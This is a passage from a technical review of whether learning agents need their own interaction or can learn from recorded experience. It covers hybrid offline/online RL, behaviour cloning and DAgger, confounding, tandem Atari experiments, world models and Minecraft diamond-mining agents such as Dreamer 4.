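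Another method, APEVE, is also designed to lose little reward while it learns. It starts with all possible policies, explores roughly, and then runs the policies most likely to reach each state and action. It uses the data to estimate the value of every remaining policy and discards those that are clearly worse than the best. Over $T$ episodes it needs about $H\log\log T$ rounds. For a billion episodes of ten steps, that is around 50 rounds, ignoring constants.

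These savings are in data, not computing time. Yin and colleagues say the low-adaptive algorithms are mostly inefficient to run, even for small tables of states, because they have to consider so many policies. Nobody has yet matched the $\log\log T$ result in environments that need neural networks.

### Adding fresh data to old records

Most agents can start with existing records and then interact to gather what is missing, which is called hybrid reinforcement learning. In an early theoretical study, Tengyang Xie and colleagues (2021) considered a learner that can, in each episode, either run the policy that produced the records or try one of its own. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) summarises their result as showing that, in the worst case, no mixture of the old policy and new ones beats the better of running only the old policy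 or ignoring it.

That result counts every episode, including those from the old policy. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano count only new episodes, which is more realistic for a company with years of logs. They also analyze how much a particular dataset helps in a particular environment, and illustrate the gain with an example with only three states.

We can think of it as a machine with three buttons, A, B and C. An operator presses one button to start it and another in the state that follows:

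- Starting with A earns a reward of 1. It usually leads to a normal state, but with probability $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ it leads to an alarm.
- Starting with B always leads to the normal state, and starting with C always leads to the alarm. Neither earns a reward.
- In the normal state, A is worth $1/2 + 6\varepsilon$ on average and the other buttons 1/2.
- In the alarm state, one button is worth 1/2 and the others nothing. The good button is A in one version of the machine and B in the other.

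The records contain plenty of data about the start and the normal state. But whoever produced them always pressed C in the alarm state, so the records look the same in both versions.

If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the alarm occurs 1% of the time from the best start. A learner with only the records can do no better than guess between A and B. Half the time it guesses wrong, and it then loses 1/2 whenever the alarm occurs, so its average loss is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$. This is 25 times the tolerance, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

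A learner without the records can quickly find the best action in the alarm state, but it also has to detect that A is better by 0.0006 in the normal state. Detecting a difference that small in noisy rewards takes a number of episodes that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The records already contain enough data to detect this difference, so a learner that has them can use its fresh episodes on the alarm state.

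| Data | Growth in fresh episodes | For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Records alone | none | fails |
| Fresh episodes alone | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
| Both, by the count of missing data | $1/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 |
| Both, by the algorithm's full guarantee | $1/\varepsilon^{8/5}$ | 2.5 million |

The last two rows differ because the algorithm doesn't know the machine's layout and has to learn how to reach the states it wants to test. Someone who knew the layout could start with C to trigger the alarm, press A ten times over ten episodes, and be almost sure of the answer. The constants differ between rows, so the table shows how the requirements grow but doesn't estimate what a real project would need.

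*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for environments with finitely many states. If the records cover everything a good policy would do except for a fraction $\sigma$ of its time, the number of new episodes needed may grow only in proportion to $\sigma$. A learner whose records miss 5% might therefore need a twentieth of the exploration it would need without them. The algorithm first estimates what the records cover. It then uses one policy to revisit that part and another to explore the rest, and applies a pessimistic offline method to all the data.

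Fresh data also let a learner check its policy. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano distinguish finding a good policy from verifying that it is good. If a hospital's records cover only the best drug, a pessimistic learner will correctly recommend it, but the records can't rule out a better one. To verify its choice, the learner needs data about every serious competitor. Data covering a single good policy are therefore enough for offline learning, but not for an agent that has to know when it can stop exploring.

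These results weaken the second claim but don't refute it. In the machine example, the learner has to interact to find the right button, because the records will never show it. But it needs only a little interaction, directed at a known gap, and can learn the rest from the records.

### When two learners see the same thing

So far in this section, data have been equally useful no matter who collected them. Experiments on animals and people test whether this holds for real learners. In a yoked experiment, one learner acts, and a partner receives the same observations but has no control over them.

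In the best-known example, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and gave them three hours a day in a lit, striped drum. In each pair, one kitten walked around the drum in a harness. Its movements carried the other kitten around in a basket, so both saw much the same stripes move past.

The kittens that walked learned to stretch out their paws when somebody lowered them towards a table. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. Their partners didn't reach for the table, and they stepped onto the two sides of the cliff about equally often.

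This is weaker evidence than it seems for the second claim, that the learner itself must act. The passive kittens behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so a short period of interaction was enough to make up for what they had missed. Richard Walk and colleagues later questioned whether movement was the cause. They reported that kittens that couldn't walk around also learned to avoid the drop when they had something interesting to watch. The kittens in the basket may have paid less attention. The original experiment also tested movements guided by sight, where an animal has to learn how its own actions change what it sees, so it provides little evidence about learning facts or plans. It didn't test deliberate exploration either, because the active kittens could only walk in a circle.

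In a 2014 study of people, Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis tested choice more directly. Participants had to learn to sort simple shapes, which varied in two features, into two categories. Some designed the shapes they wanted to see labelled, some saw shapes the experimenters had chosen, and others, the yoked participants, saw exactly the shapes that somebody in the first group had designed. People who designed their own shapes learned better than their yoked partners when the categories depended on one feature, but this advantage largely disappeared when the categories depended on a combination of both.

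Markant and Gureckis think that people choose examples to test the idea they have in mind. An example that decides between one person's two best guesses may be useless to someone with different guesses. This also explains why choosing examples doesn't always help, since people who never consider the right kind of rule won't design a test for it.

An ideal learner would keep every possible rule in mind and draw the same conclusion from the same data, no matter who chose the data. The difference between Markant and Gureckis's groups is therefore evidence about the limits of human memory and attention. It does not show whether active choice explains why people need less data than machines. Artificial agents have different limits, and some that were trained on data from another agent's exploration did better than that agent.

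## Can an agent learn to act by watching or imitating others?

In imitation learning, the learner tries to do as well as an expert by using records of what the expert did in each situation. The records contain no rewards or other information about how well the actions turned out. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the state, and then acts on its own predictions. The network never interacts with the environment during training, so a successful clone is a counterexample, at least for the task it has learned, to the second claim, that the agent itself must interact.

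A clone's actions determine what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a cloned driver drifts a little towards the verge, where the human driver never went. The records contain no example of how to steer back, so the clone's next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car may drift further. Researchers call this compounding error.

### How mistakes add up

Take a task of $H$ steps, each worth at most 1 point, and a clone that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake and earns nothing more. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so it loses at most $t\varepsilon$ points on average at that step. Over the whole task, the loss is at most

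$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on a clone's lost reward that grows with the square of the horizon. For a horizon of $H = 100$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is 100, which equals the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing. The true worst case is milder but still bad. A clone on a tightrope that errs on 1% of steps, and falls when it does, completes about 63 of the 100 steps on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would complete 99.

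DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") is the best-known remedy. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
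4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again, and repeat from the second step.

The cloned driver now gets examples of how to steer back from the verge, because it has been there and the expert has labelled what to do. This is online learning but involves no deliberate exploration, since the expert labels whatever states the learner happens to reach.

The bound for DAgger follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total reward, and let $Q^{E}_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then takes over. The lemma states that

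$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi}\Big[ Q^{E}_h\big(s_h,\pi^{E}(s_h)\big) - Q^{E}_h\big(s_h,\pi(s_h)\big) \Big],$$

where $\pi^{E}$ is the expert's policy and the average is over states that the learner itself reaches. Each term is the cost of one wrong action if the expert repaired the damage afterwards. If that cost is never more than $\mu$, and the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in its own states, the total loss is at most $\mu H \varepsilon$.

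The term $\mu$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A driver who drifts slightly can steer back within a second and loses little, so $\mu$ is small. On the tightrope $\mu$ is large, because a walker who falls early loses almost everything and the expert's advice can't help after the fall.

| Method | Where $\varepsilon$ is measured | Bound | For $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
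| Behaviour cloning | States the expert visits | $H^2\varepsilon$ | 100 |
| DAgger, mistakes cost at most 1 point | States the learner visits | $H\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| DAgger, mistakes can cost everything | States the learner visits | $H^2\varepsilon$ | 100 |

The comparison assumes that both methods achieve the same $\varepsilon$. This may overstate DAgger's advantage, because the states the learner visits can be more varied than the expert's, and the right actions in them can be harder to learn.

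### Cloning without the penalty

The gap between 100 and 1 was long the main theoretical argument for interactive imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the way theorists counted mistakes. (Dylan Foster also worked on the game-show example of offline learning.)

A clone with an average error rate of 1% might err on a random 1% of steps, which spoils most episodes, or it might do everything wrong in one episode out of 100 and nothing wrong in the rest. Scattered mistakes are easy to detect, because 100 demonstrations of 100 steps contain 10,000 actions, and the clone would disagree with about 100 of them. Concentrated mistakes are easy to miss, because 100 demonstrations have a 37% chance of including no such episode, but they lower the average score by at most 1 point. The older analysis assumed mistakes that were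 as harmful as the scattered kind and as hard to detect as the concentrated kind.

Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of episodes in which the clone would disagree with the expert at least once. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so this share is the same whichever of them is acting. If the share is $\rho$ and the total reward in an episode is at most $R$, the clone earns at most $R\rho$ less than the expert on average.

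To keep $\rho$ small, the learner minimises the log loss, which language models also use in training. Each recorded action costs $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave it. An action with probability 0.99 costs about 0.01, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The costs in an episode add up to the log loss for the expert's whole sequence of actions, so the method fits whole episodes. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

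$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, a maximum reward of 100 and a 5% risk of failure, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the loss below 1 point. The horizon doesn't appear, except that $R$ equals $H$ when every step can earn a point. The loss then grows in proportion to $H$, as it does for DAgger with recoverable mistakes. Three conditions matter most:

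- **The candidates must include the expert's policy.** A network that is too small to represent it can make mistakes that no amount of data removes.
- **The policy must use the same parameters at every step.** With a separate network for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the penalty returns.
- **The expert must be deterministic.** If the expert acts partly at random, a learner may need on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations when every step carries a reward, and in the worst case interaction doesn't reduce this.

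Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, interaction can't improve on this growth with $H$. In their example, which has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method loses at least a constant times $H/n$, even though a single mistake lowers the score by at most 1 point.

When they lengthened episodes from 50 to 500 steps, the clone's shortfall, as a share of the expert's reward, stayed roughly the same in a simulated walking task and fell slightly in an Atari game. In a third task, where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly, longer sequences made the clone worse. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences grew.

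### What interaction still adds

The result measures the expert's effort in whole demonstrations, but an expert who answers questions can label just a few states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, prove that interactive methods can beat cloning when effort is measured per labelled state. They found the same in experiments with simulated robots, as long as interactive labels didn't take much more effort than recorded ones.

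Interaction can also let a learner ignore parts of the expert's behaviour that are hard to copy. In a two-step example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but its second can correct any bad first action. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger needs only a few episodes because it learns the correction.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general method called OVI. Like DAgger, OVI queries the expert about states the learner reaches, but it uses the answers to estimate how good each action is rather than to copy every choice. For example, a delivery driver might choose arbitrarily between two equally fast streets at every junction. A learner that copies the driver has to memorise all these choices, while one that has learned the streets are equally fast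 can take either.

An offline learner can't safely use this freedom, because the other street may lead to places the driver never recorded. Viano and colleagues prove that when a learner can represent only the expert's value function, it may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even in a task with two steps and two candidate value functions. With interaction, the requirement no longer depends on the number of states. However, the number of questions needed for this guarantee grows at least as fast as the fifth power of the horizon.

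In four small control tasks with an expert network 64 neurons wide, learners of the same width did well with both cloning and DAgger. As the learner's network shrank, both methods did worse, while OVI still performed well with only two neurons per layer. DAgger lets the learner ask the expert what to do, so its decline shows that asking the expert wasn't enough by itself. Companies face a similar mismatch when they train a small language model to copy a larger one.

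An example from Foster and colleagues, which they call somewhat contrived, supports the third claim, about deliberate exploration. In their environment, a single state reveals which policy the expert is following, but the expert never goes there. A learner that clones the expert never sees that state, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there. A learner that visits the state on purpose identifies the policy within a few episodes.

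### Robots that never match the expert exactly

Counting mistakes this way assumes that a clone can choose exactly the same action as the expert. That is reasonable for a chess move or a word, but a robot's action may be a motor force that can take any value in a range. A clone can get arbitrarily close to the expert's force without ever matching it. If any difference counts as a mistake, every episode contains one, and the bound is useless.

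What matters is then whether small differences grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems that are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. They nevertheless prove that, for some systems of this kind, any smooth and deterministic clone has an error during use that grows at least as fast as

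$$1.05^{H} \times (\text{error on the expert's data}),$$

up to a ceiling and leaving out constants. At 5% growth per step, a deviation of one millimetre reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. If the learner knew how the system responded to its actions, it could rule out policies that destabilise the system. The same lower bound applies to offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the rewards. For systems that are unstable to begin with, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth.

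Some common techniques, such as action chunking and diffusion policies, help in the stable case. In action chunking, the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Doing nothing led to larger errors at first, but eventually to smaller errors than any learned policy.

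Better data can also be enough. If the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, plain behavioural cloning avoids most of the compounding errors. Someone can provide this coverage without letting the learner act.

The walking task that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions, but its clones did not get worse over 500 steps, so exponential growth doesn't occur in every robot task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that low error on demonstrations doesn't guarantee success in use. It attributes failures to poor coverage, training choices and distribution shift rather than to supervised learning itself. It adds that learning from human demonstrations has solved some tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison couldn't.

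### When the expert knows more than the learner

So far, the expert and the learner have seen the same state. Suppose instead that a doctor can tell at the bedside how ill each patient is, but doesn't write it down, and gives drug B to the sickest. In the records, more patients die on B than on A. A learner that estimates the drugs' effects from these records may conclude that B is harmful, even if it saves lives. This is called confounding, where a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. A clone would instead prescribe B about as often as the doctor did, but to the wrong patients.

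More records of the same kind wouldn't help in either case. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore treats imitation from confounded demonstrations without access to the environment or the expert as a separate problem.

A clone can also mistake an effect for a cause even when nothing is hidden from it. Suppose a camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking, so the clone may learn to brake only when the light is on. When the clone drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. DAgger can correct it because the expert would label situations where the clone fails to brake as "brake".

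A model that predicts whole sequences of actions and results can also be misled by its own actions. Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem, known as self-delusion, in 2021. Suppose a doctor knows from an unrecorded test which of two drugs, A or B, suits each patient, and prescribes that drug every day. The right drug helps on 60% of days and the wrong one on 40%. A model trained on the doctor's records learns that whenever the doctor gave A, A was the right drug. The model then has to treat a new patient without the test, and picks A by chance. A then appears in its input, and the model infers that A must be right, as if the doctor had chosen it.

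If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $a$ the action, the model updates its belief by the first rule when it should use the second:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,\pi^{E}(a \mid \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta).$$

Here "do" means that the model chose the action itself, without access to $\theta$, so the action is not evidence about $\theta$. After five days on which A doesn't help, the correct probability that A is the right drug is about 12%. The deluded model still assigns it 100% and keeps prescribing A.

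Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires an expert to be available during training. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Ortega's group holds that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to train an agent to imitate the expert when the agent is deployed. This is an argument for the second claim in cases where the expert has hidden knowledge.

### Learning how to find out

Lampinen and colleagues accept that passive learning has limits but point out that passive data can include experiments. For example, the data in a scientific paper come from interventions, and they are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. A learner can therefore copy a strategy for discovering causes and apply it to a case where the cause is unknown.

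In the five-variable experiment, the expert's opening tests were easy to clone because the same actions work whatever the causal links are. The learner could also learn the expert's final move because the tests had put the relevant information into the learner's input. The learner could therefore avoid self-delusion, since the expert's choices didn't depend on important facts that the learner couldn't see.

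Lampinen and colleagues compared that agent's choices with those of four simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value. The agent matched the optimal choices more closely than any of the rules did. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test each of those five once and leave the others alone, even for combinations of variables it had never seen in training.

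The training data had to be varied. The main experiment used 1,277 different patterns of causal links. With 428, the agent handled new links less well, and with 195 it did poorly. So an agent learning a strategy still needs data that cover enough different problems for the strategy to work on new ones.

In a visual task, agents learned much better when they also had to predict explanations during training. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determined the reward in each episode. The agent could change objects to make one of them unique in some feature, then pick it up to see whether it earned a reward. The explanations included the name of the relevant feature and the reason an object was correct.

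In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so agents couldn't tell from actions and rewards which feature mattered. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture tended to choose by texture. The explanations settled a question that agents would otherwise have needed an experiment to answer, but whoever wrote them had to know the answer already.

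Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the visual task in words and gave the model four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could then discover by experiment that the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. With these shorter examples, the model did much worse on texture when texture, the last feature in the testing order, was the one left out, and no example then contained more than one failed experiment.

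They acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the agents had few possible experiments to choose from. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding is no longer a problem. They expect agents that also train actively to develop more robust causal strategies, partly because good demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes.

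## How well do agents do when trained only on recorded experience?

Theory leaves open how often offline learning fails in practice. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) investigated this with a software version of the experiment with kittens in a striped drum. They trained pairs of neural networks to play Atari games, a setup they call tandem learning. Both networks in a pair had the same design and learned from the same data in the same order, but only the active one chose the moves that produced the data. The passive one played only in tests.

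The two networks differed only in their random starting weights. Each learned to estimate the value of every available action from what was on the screen. The active agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It played 200 million steps, and both agents took a long test after every million.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from the same data that its partner learned from successfully. It kept up only in easy games such as Pong. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of the situations in the data. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also increasingly overestimated the value of some actions during training. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same gap with other kinds of agent and in simpler control tasks.

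### Why the passive agent fell behind

One possible cause was that these networks, like fitted Q-iteration, learn from targets based on their own estimates, so an early error can cause later ones. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets. The overestimates disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only slightly.

Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so its weaker performance was not due to too little training. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, improved both agents, but the gap between them remained.

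More varied data did help. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent came closer to its performance. The gap stayed about the same when the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which adds randomness but no new kinds of action.

In a stricter test, researchers copied a partly trained agent, froze the original, and kept training the copy on games the original played. The copy started with the same weights, so it was learning from games played by its own initial policy. Its play still collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions for the recorded actions became accurate, but it still played very badly.

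For example, suppose the records come from an agent that has 18 actions to choose from and acts at random 1% of the time. Each action it normally rejects in a given situation makes up only about 0.06% of the records for that situation. If the usual action is worth 10 and a rejected one is worth 4, the network's estimate for the rejected one may drift up to 11 as the network adjusts to other data. This error hardly affects the network's accuracy on the records, but in the test, the agent trained on them takes the bad action every time. An online agent would make the same mistake, get 4, and correct the estimate.

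Ostrovski and colleagues therefore attribute the performance gap between the agents to a combination of causes. The data poorly cover the actions that the active agent rejected, and the passive network tends to generalise wrongly about them. Further tests supported this explanation. When the passive network shared all but its last layer with the active one, it played equally well. When it learned to copy the active network's estimates for every action, even those the active agent hadn't taken, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed.

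They also mixed games played by the passive agent itself into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when these games made up 10–20% of the data, and disappeared at 50%. They concluded that some experience of one's own is "for the most part *necessary*" for learning to act, unless the method includes strong constraints or other helpful assumptions.

That exception is important because the tandem agents did not use the pessimism that theorists recommend for offline learning. They also trained on only the latest million steps at any time. Ostrovski and colleagues note that other researchers had obtained strong offline results from a full record of 200 million steps, although in their own tests a larger store of data mostly delayed the decline. The tandem experiments are therefore good evidence that a standard online algorithm needs online data, but much weaker evidence about algorithms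 designed for fixed datasets.

### Practising in a world model

An agent can use a world model to practise actions that aren't in the record, which might avoid this problem. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* tested this on 31 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and small video games. The agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It trains a world model on real experience and trains the policy only on imagined experience, which the model generates.

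The study compared three agents:

- The active agent collected its own data over a million steps.
- The tandem agent received the active agent's training batches in their original order.
- The passive agent had the active agent's whole record from the start and sampled from it at random.

Both offline agents generally did worse than the active one. The passive agent sometimes improved faster at first, because it could learn from high-scoring episodes immediately, but its performance was less stable later. In a few tasks, such as a simple version of Space Invaders, it matched the active agent.

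The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of self-correction. If the world model wrongly predicts a reward behind a wall, the policy learns to go there by practising in the model's simulations. An active agent then tries this in the real environment, finds nothing, and corrects the model by training on the result. An offline agent keeps practising with the error. When tested, it heads for places the record barely covers, where the model's predictions are even worse.

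In a small maze, all three agents learned from the same million steps, but only the active agent reached the goal. Those steps covered its final route much better than the routes the others tried to take. The median location on the active agent's route had 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 on the passive agent's route and 37 on the tandem agent's.

Errors in the world model explained only part of the gap between the two agents. When the tandem agent used an exact copy of the active agent's world model throughout training, the gap almost disappeared in a hopping task but remained large for a four-legged robot. A world model that is good enough for one policy may be inaccurate in the situations where another policy practises.

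Agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's record, which the researchers treated as expert data, did worse than agents trained on all of it. This is consistent with the theorem that data from an expert can be enough, because that theorem is about learners that imitate the expert or avoid poorly covered actions. An agent that practises freely in a world model also needs data about the mistakes it might make.

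One of the two methods that closed the gap was training on data from an agent that deliberately sought out situations where several predictors disagreed. This worked in most tasks, but in two hard ones pure exploration produced too little useful data. For the four-legged robot, weighting exploration and the task reward equally worked better than using the task reward alone. The researchers recommend adding exploratory data to large robotics datasets, which mostly contain expert demonstrations.

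The other was to let the passive agent collect some data itself. About 10% was enough to match the active agent. An adaptive version collected more only when its world model did much worse on the agent's own test episodes than on the record. It needed an average of 5.67%, ranging from 0.5% in Space Invaders to 9.8% for a robot arm picking up and placing an object. These figures exclude the test episodes, which the agent also had to play in the real environment. Even so, the results fit the theory of hybrid learning, because a little fresh data made up for the gaps in the record.

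### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a much harder test of learning from recordings. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, where the player has to find materials and make tools. To get a diamond, the player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

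In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) of OpenAI tried to teach an agent from online gameplay videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours of play with their key presses and mouse movements. A model trained on these recordings learned to infer the actions from the pictures, and then labelled the online videos. The Decoder reported that OpenAI collected nearly 270,000 hours of video and cut them to just under 70,000 hours of gameplay. The agent learned from the labelled videos by behaviour cloning.

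The cloned agent could gather wood and make simple items, but it didn't get diamonds. OpenAI then trained it by reinforcement learning in the game itself. According to OpenAI, the resulting agent made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that started the same reinforcement learning from random weights never learned to collect logs. So in this experiment, imitation alone wasn't enough to get diamonds, but online learning worked only for the agent that had first learned from recordings.

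DreamerV3 then learned to get diamonds without human recordings. Each agent played 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours, and got a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from logs to a diamond. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond during training, but at the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. They also had an easier interface than VPT, with single commands for making tools and a simpler way to break blocks.

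Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried the opposite approach with Dreamer 4, which learned only from recordings. They used 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor data and trained the agent in three phases:

1. A world model learned to predict the next images from earlier images and actions.
2. The agent learned to copy the contractors' actions in 20 smaller tasks, such as mining stone, and to predict when a task had earned a reward.
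3. Starting from recorded situations, the agent practised inside the world model, and reinforcement learning made successful actions more likely.

In the third phase, training sorted the imagined steps into a set $D^{+}$, where the result was at least as good as expected, and a set $D^{-}$, where it was worse. It then minimised

$$-\frac{1}{2|D^{+}|}\sum_{D^{+}} \log \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{2|D^{-}|}\sum_{D^{-}} \log \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{0.3}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}\big],$$

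where $N$ is the number of imagined steps. The first term makes good actions more likely, and the second makes bad ones less likely. The third penalises the policy for moving away from the cloned policy $\pi_{\text{clone}}$, with KL measuring the difference between the two. This penalty keeps the agent near behaviour that the recordings cover, so it probably reduces the tendency to exploit errors in the world model.

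Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item:

| Item | VPT, cloning only | Cloning contractors from scratch | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
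| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of imagined practice, because they show the same agent before and after the third phase of training, which produces Dreamer 4. Practice made little difference to the early items, which the cloned agent already obtained almost every time. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29% and cut the average time to get one from 17 minutes to 13. An agent can therefore become better than a clone without any new contact with the environment.

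The diamond result is much less certain. A rate of 0.7% means seven successes in 1,000 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. It also can't show that Dreamer 4 is better than the other agents that found diamonds, because their tests were so different:

| Agent | Recorded play (hours) | Online play (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,500, plus 270,000 of web video before editing | 194,000 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute episodes |
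| DreamerV3 | 0 | 1,400 | Diamond in 0.4% of 30-minute episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 | 0 | Diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, which is correct if we count all the video OpenAI collected. If we count only the 70,000 hours left after editing, the ratio is about 28. DreamerV3 needed fewer hours of play than either Dreamer 4 or VPT, although it used an easier interface.

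Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in new worlds without having played the game. This is a counterexample, at least for this task, to the strong sense of the second claim, that the agent itself must interact during training. It doesn't contradict the first claim, because the contractors had to play to make the recordings. They also already knew how to play, so the agent didn't have to discover that it needed iron to get diamonds.

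During the test, the researchers also gave the agent a fixed list of subtasks, which started with collecting ten logs and ended with mining diamonds. An agent cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with the subtasks, but in only 0.1% without them. Dreamer 4 therefore learned the individual skills from recordings but relied on people for much of the plan.

Dreamer 4's world model also has clear limits. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, when Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it, the player completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. The researchers suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data in future work.

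Most of the recordings don't need to include actions. When the researchers supplied the key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85% or 100% of the accuracy it gained from all of them, depending on the measure. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two unusual regions of the game for which it had seen video but no key presses. If this works outside games, ordinary video could teach an agent much of what it needs to know about the world. However, these tests measured prediction, and an agent can predict well and still act badly, as the tandem experiments showed.

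### Robots that practise

Offline learning would be most useful for robots, because a partly trained robot can break things. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ how the company improved one of these models by letting robots practise.

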